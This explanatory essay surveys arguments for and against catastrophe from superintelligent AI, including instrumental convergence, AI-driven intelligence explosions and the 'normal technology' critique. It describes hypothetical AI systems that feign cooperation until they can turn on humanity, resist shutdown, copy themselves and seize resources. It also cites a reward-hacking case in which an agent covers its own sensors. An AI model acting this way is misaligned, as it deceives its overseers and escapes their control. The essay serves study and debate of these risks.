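# Arguments for and against catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and their effect on public and policy attention

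## The argument in outline and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter. Nobody has built one yet. Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that such a system would probably pursue goals of its own, gain power, and permanently disempower or kill humanity. The worry long belonged to a small circle, but it has reached the top of the field. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists according to MIRI's *The Problem*, signed a statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has made the case for longer than almost anyone.)

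Other researchers find the argument unconvincing. Some critics also think talk of extinction pulls attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

### The terms

An agent is a system that pursues objectives and chooses its actions using a model of the world. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a person who wants to travel to New York, buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. A language model that only answers questions is barely an agent. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that it becomes more of one when developers embed it in software that carries out its plans and reports the results back to it.

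A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. If someone wants a plane ticket in order to see an old friend, seeing the friend is the final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one, which they have no reason to pursue if the friend cancels. Having a goal in this sense does not require feelings. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which tries to win against every opponent and changes its plans when the opponent blocks them, but needs no human-like desires to do so.

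Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users meant it to have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a case from AI research in which a simulated agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it would see none. Misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad points out that, on the usual definitions, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, so a misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous.

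An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Unlike other disasters, it allows no recovery. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restrict the term to extinction because most of the public debate is about that. The wider definition suits the argument better because the argument's last step is loss of control, which people could survive without ever regaining control.

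### The premises

Writers divide the argument up differently, but most versions share a core:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. It may arrive quickly, through an *intelligence explosion*: AI systems improve AI, the improved systems improve it faster, and capability rises very quickly.
3. Its goals need not be good ones. Behind this stands the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
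4. Most final goals give an agent reasons to seek power. Behind this stands the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.
5. Reliably giving a superintelligence good goals is hard.
6. A misaligned superintelligence could therefore disempower humanity, which means that people would lose the ability to decide what happens to them.

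The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) shows how the steps fit together in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. That goal is not hostile to anyone. But the system could calculate more decimals with more computers and none if it were switched off, so people who might switch it off or change its goal are obstacles. It could cooperate with its makers for years, because cooperation gets it more decimals. Once it expected to get further by destroying the human species, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Greater intelligence would not prevent this, since it would only make the system better at reaching the goal it has. The outcome therefore depends on whether its makers can give it a better goal.

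The list omits two assumptions. The first is that a superintelligence would be an agent. Tarsney calls it an open question whether a sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. MIRI goes further and holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-directed behaviour. The second assumption is that somebody would use a misaligned system, which is why Carlsmith describes misaligned systems that are still "superficially attractive to deploy".

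Speed, however, is less essential to the argument than it looks. Swoboda and colleagues include the intelligence explosion as a step in their reconstruction, while Carlsmith puts little weight on it. A fast rise in AI capability increases the danger because it leaves people less time to notice and correct a mistake, but a slow rise would still end in trouble if nobody found a way to correct it.

### Claims about what could happen and what would

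Several of these premises are claims about what is possible, and they do not establish that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose five things must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. If each has a 90% chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the chance of all five is about 59%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. Every step is possible in both cases, so anyone who says that superintelligence would *probably* disempower humanity has to defend a stronger claim at each step.

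| Premise | Kind of claim | What "probably" requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build superintelligence | Possibility | That they are likely to build it |
| It may arrive quickly | Possibility | A likely speed, compared with the time people need to correct errors |
| Its goals need not be good | Possibility | That real training methods are likely to produce bad goals |
| Most goals give reasons to seek power | What would be useful to most agents | That real systems are likely to act on those reasons, to a catastrophic degree |
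| Giving it good goals is hard | Likelihood of failure | That developers are likely to fail and to deploy the system anyway |
| It could disempower humanity | Possibility | That it is likely to try and to succeed |

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis means most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, not that it is easy in practice to give a machine any particular goal. The thesis undermines the hope that a very intelligent machine would be kind because it was intelligent, but it does not establish how likely an unkind one is. Bostrom also claims that a superintelligence devoted to calculating the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This claim does not follow from the thesis and needs separate support.

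The two kinds of claim are easiest to confuse in the premise about power. Bostrom's definition goes from the observation that certain things would help with a wide range of goals to the conclusion that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad treats these as separate claims. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent that did seek some power might still stop far short of taking over the world. The argument requires agents that seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that to be likely.

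An obvious reply is that the would-be bank robber holds back because of other values, which a machine that cared only about pi would lack. The reply works for that machine, but applying it to AI systems more generally depends on the premise that good goals are hard to instil. If training usually gives a system a decent set of competing concerns, the fact that power would help it does not show that it will seize power.

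Tarsney presents the argument as one about confidence, which assumes less and reaches a more modest conclusion. If agents tend by default to seek power, if intelligence guarantees no particular goals, and if developers cannot be sure of a system's values before they release it, then nobody should be *extremely* confident that a new system lacks this tendency. That may be reason enough for caution, since everyone's future is at stake. The argument does not show that catastrophe is more likely than not, and Tarsney is unsure how much weight it deserves overall, particularly because alignment may turn out not to be hard.

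Others claim much more. MIRI states its premises as likelihoods (a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals), and its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and reached a far lower estimate. The research project AI Impacts, in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, judges a closely related argument "suggestive but not watertight".

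### Where the argument comes from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the first piece of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later worry is about whether that condition would hold, but Good was not pessimistic about the project. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

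Eliezer Yudkowsky also began with hope, founding the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, according to Burden and colleagues' *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features that would make such a system benevolent. The institute later stopped trying to bring about advanced AI and turned to its dangers, and in 2012 it took the name MIRI. In a text from before the name change, the institute dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction. It saw the danger in indifference, because AI systems might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive.

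The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why an indifferent machine might still resist being turned off. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so by its own measure almost any action that keeps it running is better than one that lets somebody unplug it. By the same reasoning, it would copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro said almost every sufficiently powerful system would behave this way unless its designers took great care.

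Bostrom named the two theses in 2012. He also came up with the best-known illustration, a machine told to make paperclips that turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered these ideas. Burden and colleagues describe how it won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and brought the concern to a much wider audience.

In much of this work, the trouble starts when a machine follows an instruction too literally, as in the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Developers of modern AI, however, do not write down a system's goals. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the system has. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rebuilt the argument on this fact. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds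 It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains their analogy with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. This produced people who like sweetness and now make sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. Training that rewards helpful answers might likewise produce a system that cares about something only loosely connected with helping.

This change affects how objections should be judged. A system that understands what people mean does not fit the Midas story, and today's language models understand a great deal. But MIRI replies that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. According to the newer version of the argument, developers are still far from being able to give a system a goal of their choosing, even a careless one.

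Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) conclude in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They insist that people can still prevent such a machine from being built. The book, which its publisher describes as an instant *New York Times* bestseller, brought the strongest form of the argument to general readers.

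### Misuse is a different danger

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by doing exactly what somebody asks. Swoboda and colleagues separate accidents and misuse from cases where a system pursues goals that conflict with human interests. As an example of the potential for misuse, they cite a drug-design system that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. This did not require superintelligence, and the software had no aims of its own.

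The six premises concern only misaligned goals, and someone who rejects all of them could still fear an engineered plague. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not any system escapes control. Nielsen observes that many people find a rogue machine implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. Solving misalignment would not prevent misuse, and might make it worse, since a reliably obedient system is also more useful to a murderer.

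### The harms critics put first

Many critics would rather talk about what AI does now. Misinformation, privacy violations, and biased data that lead to biased decisions come up repeatedly in the complaints that Swoboda and colleagues collect from newspapers, blogs and interviews. Immediate harms, meaning those that AI causes now or soon, also include discrimination, fraud, job loss, surveillance and harm to children. In a 2024 interview, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea that AI systems might destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that focusing on it takes attention away from things that matter now.

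Those are separate objections that call for different evidence. Whether the argument for catastrophe is sound depends on its premises and on what tests of real systems show about them. The distraction claim, that the argument draws attention from immediate harms, depends on what people worry about, what legislatures take up and where money goes. Deciding whether the argument is sound therefore doesn't settle whether it crowds out other concerns.

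## What superintelligence means and whether it can be built

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the term as any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, however it works and whether or not it is conscious. Human-level general AI, often called AGI, does not meet this definition because it does nearly everything only about as well as a capable person. A chess program does not meet it either, because it greatly outperforms people only at chess.

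Politicians use the word more loosely. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling the most advanced AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, as Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to *Speed superintelligence* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human mind would get through a year of thinking in about nine hours. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, points out that the outside world would seem very slow to it. At that speed, a one-month laboratory experiment would seem to take more than eighty years.

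The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. It does best at work that can be split into parts, and its makers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Such a system can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, however many of them try and however long they take.

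If people ever build software as clever as Einstein, they can make a million copies and run them on faster chips. That would give them the speed and collective forms of superintelligence, even if no mind could be much cleverer than Einstein.

### A chess engine, a company and the mathematics of 2026

The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, but it only plays chess, so it is too narrow to count as superintelligent. It does show that a machine can far outdo people at something without working the way a brain does.

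Companies are harder to classify, because Boeing can design an airliner, which no single person could do, and large firms outperform the best individual at many tasks. They still don't qualify as collective superintelligences, because Bostrom's comparison is with any current cognitive system, including existing companies. They are also poor at work that can't be divided, such as playing chess, where a thousand mediocre players together don't match a grandmaster.

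"Better than the best humans" could mean better than any one person or better than people working together. The argument for catastrophe depends on the second meaning, since an AI that tried to disempower humanity would face governments, armies and companies.

The closest candidates so far come from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), calls it perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

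Ten thousand agents dividing up a problem closely resemble Bostrom's collective form, and they outperform human mathematicians on these problems by a large margin. But evidence of the same margin in other fields is missing. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

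### Easy questions that models still get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of a panel of AI models got it wrong and at least three out of four people solved it without tools. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants.

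The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers then measured how often each model got a whole family of four variants right, answering each variant correctly four times. On that measure, those five averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63%, and the weakest model, a small one from Google, scored 19%.

This standard is severe, since a system that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 85% of the time. The human testers didn't have to meet it. They answered one question from each family once and were right 91% of the time, worse than the best models on a single try. So the study doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people overall.

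The models did best on mathematics and worst on visual questions, while people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. In another 8%, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail the researchers had changed.

More thinking time helps much more on some kinds of questions than on others. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its reliability rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions. Switching to a newer model produced a larger gain on visual questions, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62%.

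A system that miscounts the mugs in a picture is not better than people at nearly everything, so it does not meet the definition of superintelligence. It might still be dangerous, because it could be far better than people at skills that matter more for gaining power, such as breaking into computers and planning a campaign.

### Objections to the very idea

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, object that intelligence is not well defined, "let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale", and that comparing species makes the problem worse. Scott Alexander (2025), in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes this passage and answers with a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Is a very long, very thin snake larger than a person? It depends on how one measures, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person on any sensible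 measure. (Alexander is one of the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.)

The joke is fair, but the definition doesn't need a single scale. A machine that beats people at writing, planning, physics and nearly everything else is ahead however anyone weights the tasks. The objection is stronger against the popular picture of intelligence as a ladder, with mice at the bottom, Einstein near the top and superintelligence a few rungs higher. That picture suggests that progress in one skill must bring the others along, and a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't reliably count objects would be evidence against that.

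Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that superintelligence is impossible. They say a computer can run only what somebody can express in mathematics. They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system that keeps changing along with its surroundings, and that no mathematical model can capture such a system well enough to reproduce its behavior. They think training on data does not solve this problem, because past data are a poor guide to a system that keeps changing. They conclude that machines will never have general intelligence or master human language.

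The usual reply is that a machine can match what people do without modelling the brain, as Stockfish does in chess. Williams, who is sympathetic to scepticism about superintelligence, thinks responsible sceptics should not assume that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that machines could never replicate. AI's mathematical results in 2026 do not refute Landgrebe and Smith, who could say that computers were always going to do well in a closed, formal domain like proof. Language is a bigger problem for them, because open-ended conversation was supposed to be out of reach and is now what AI is best known for.

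In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. He thinks that if it is possible, it is many key innovations away, and that simply scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough".

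Newport's argument doesn't justify his title. Not knowing whether superintelligence is possible is a reason for uncertainty, but calling it a fairy tale implies certainty that it is false. He also stresses that AI is much more than language models, including systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars. That supports his case against the leading labs, but it also means that the missing innovations could come from elsewhere in the field. Nor have the labs relied only on making models larger, since today's models also reason before they answer and work in teams.

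The trend so far shows little sign of a ceiling. Williams cites measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Length here means how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The trend could stop, and the measurements cover only software tasks.

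Several older sceptical forecasts underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams thinks critics can no longer dismiss these systems as "stochastic parrots" that recombine their training text, or confidently announce that deep learning is about to "hit a wall".

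Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been less accurate than forecasts of its technical progress. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its social predictions were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded.

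### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative to the superintelligence view focuses on that gap between what AI can do and what it changes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may be as transformative as electricity, which they also consider "normal." They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to advise treating it as a tool that people can and should control. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

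Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. In the later guide, they attribute human power to the mastery of tools, including AI, and not to better brains. To illustrate this, they suggest that a time traveller from the ancient savanna could not predict elections. If they are right, better AI will make people more powerful instead of leaving them behind.

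The distinction between intelligence and power is reassuring only while people control the AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. Such a company could be very powerful, but its human boss would depend on the AI's advice being honest. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

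### How quickly AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because a new method changes little until people put it to use. Narayanan describes the stages in slides for the World Bank: researchers develop a method, such as the language model; companies turn it into products, such as a code editor; individuals try the products; and organisations, habits and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and a more capable model removes only some of them.

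One of their examples is a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis in hospitals. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, and experiences like this make institutions cautious. Another is self-driving cars, which took two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads kill people, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself.

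Alexander quotes both cases but thinks they concern the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users will set the pace and general-purpose chatbots spread without any institution's permission. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay in automating driving may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could improve.

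The dispute over doctors' use of AI is largely about what counts as use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They add that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

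The claim that AI will spread slowly has held up fairly well for the economy as a whole. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a hostile reply from 2026, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But a catastrophe could happen before slower adopters, such as the average hospital, use the technology. Alexander names the AI labs, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most, and the labs already use their own latest models. If superintelligence emerged inside a lab, caution elsewhere in the economy would not have delayed it.

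### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than humans at the tasks that confer power. They argue that predicting politics, unlike chess, does not reward enormous amounts of computation, because a trained team with simple tools can already extract nearly all the useful information from the available data, and the rest is chance. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

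Alexander answers that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were already close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological limit, since training, better data and AI itself all raise what people can do. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test. The more AI the human team may use, the less we can learn from a tie with the machine about what the humans contributed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both predictions have failed or soon will.

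Even if there is a ceiling on skill at tasks like persuasion and forecasting, it limits only quality. A system that persuades no better than a good salesperson could still talk to millions of people at once, with a different pitch for each. A proof that nobody can forecast elections much better than today's experts would not rule out Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence.

### Resilience, and what changed in 2026

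Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover, whatever form the harm takes. They oppose drastic measures to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their opposition covers aggressive safety laws, such as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but leaves room for laws on deepfakes or job loss.

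In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor argues that an AI policy that relies on one chokepoint is brittle, while resilience spreads defences across society. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. Its basic techniques are public, and rival states can match the leading models within months. Kapoor concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion therefore offers no protection against misuse, and the case for safety has to rest on whether defenders can keep up.

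A policy of resilience also works only if society survives the first disaster. That is a reasonable assumption for fraud, cyberattacks and most epidemics, but not for an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor can set this problem aside because they reject the idea of a sudden jump in capability and expect society to have time to learn from smaller failures. Their policy depends more on that expectation than on what they say about the meaning of intelligence.

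They have become more open about this. In 2025 they wrote that AI systems improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. They admitted only in a footnote that success at such self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave this kind of self-improvement as the example. He expects people and AI to achieve a "co-superintelligence", and does not expect a laboratory milestone that suddenly puts everyone out of work.

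By November, Kapoor and colleagues had founded STABL, a research organisation whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They plan to repeat their test of AI agents as researchers whenever better models appear.

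## Whether AI progress could feed on itself

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a manageable transition depends on no sudden jump in what AI can do. The main reason to expect one is that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

### From Good to Chalmers

Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*).

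Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 1% better, which designs one that is 0.1% better, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but the total improvement never gets much above 11%. Good's argument requires the improvements to stay large, and he doesn't say why they would.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are:

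1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each line, meaning provided that nothing stops people or machines from using the abilities they have. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them. His "before long" means within centuries and his "soon after" means within decades, whereas Bostrom's "fast takeoff" lasts minutes, hours or days.

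For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually be able to produce it too, if necessary by copying the brain in software. The second premise depends on how people get to AI. Some methods of producing human-level intelligence, such as having children, cannot be extended to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers expects AI to come from a method that people can extend. Today's training methods fit that description, since labs have been extending them for years with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.

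The third premise, which produces the explosion, relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound and Good's conclusion follows. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could stop this process, but he took more seriously the possibility that people or machines would choose not to continue it.

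The thesis is hard to test because nobody has a unit of intelligence for saying that one system is 10% more intelligent than another. The modern version of the argument replaces intelligence with quantities that researchers can at least try to measure.

### AI systems as AI researchers

Good and Chalmers write as if a machine would redesign itself. The modern version requires only that a lab use its current models to build the next ones, by having them write code, prepare data, and plan and run experiments. This has already happened on a small scale. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found some that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

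The fullest statement of the case is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson and Eth, 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and Eth ask what would happen once AI could do every part of AI research. They assume that the number and quality of chips stay fixed and only software improves, because sceptics often object that faster progress would need better chips, which come from factories that take years to build. They count as software nearly everything else that goes into an AI system: its architecture, training method and data, and the tools that developers build around it.

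They argue that a lab in this position could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Those researchers would develop better software, which would let the same chips run more or better researchers, so the next round of improvements would arrive sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, which works against this acceleration.

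### A simple model

Which of those two forces is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort is all the research anyone has done so far, and capability is how much research the software can do on a fixed set of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the effort each month is proportional to capability.

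Doubling capability requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Research then goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
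| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 75 months |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | About 1,000 years |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings fit within about 41 months, at which point the model gives infinite capability. No real system will reach that, so the model must fail at some earlier point, but it can't be used to predict where. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential, which still multiplies capability a thousandfold in a decade.

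The model leaves out several factors that would make progress slower than it predicts. Software can only get so efficient on a given chip, so *r* should fall as software approaches that limit. Experiments use computing power as well as researchers' time. Training a new AI system takes months, and a million researchers working in parallel will duplicate some of each other's work. On the other hand, labs would keep buying chips, which the model also leaves out, and AI would speed up research well before it could do all the work itself.

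### Estimates of r

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the usual way to estimate *r*, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency is higher when a system needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance.

Davidson and Eth collected efficiency measurements from several fields. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models from 2012 to 2023, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The price of running a language model at a given standard halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on an efficiency doubling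 time of about 6 months. Such rates can't be taken for granted, since in one survey of algorithms outside AI, close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved over several decades.

With efficiency doubling every 6 months, *r* is above 1 if research effort takes longer than 6 months to double. If effort doubles once a year, *r* is 2. Davidson and Eth use the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort. Whitfill and Wu read earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues as showing that an *r* above 1 is possible but that the evidence is mixed. In a later paper, Davidson and Houlden use a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress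 more than ten years into that time.

That range runs from progress that dies out to progress that accelerates extremely fast. The midpoint is so close to 1 that a modest error in either growth rate would change the answer.

Past gains from better algorithms may overstate what labs could achieve during an explosion on fixed hardware, because some algorithms work better the more computing power a lab uses. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a new technique improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a small training run but by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. In the past, labs got the larger gains from techniques like this because they greatly increased the size of their training runs after discovering them, which they could not do on fixed hardware.

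Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because a lab probably compares each year's algorithms with the previous year's, and its training runs don't grow very much in a year. In another made-up example, correcting for scale reduces an apparent threefold gain to 2.5-fold. Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

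Whether AI progress could feed on itself also depends on where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If much of the improvement came from more good text becoming available, an AI working on fixed hardware could not simply repeat it. This does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers could filter data and write new training examples. The experiments were also far smaller than the training runs at leading labs.

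### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion make an extraordinary claim about growth without giving the strong evidence it needs. Thorstad's reasons for doubt are that good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, physical resources run out, and large increases in resources often bring only small increases in performance.

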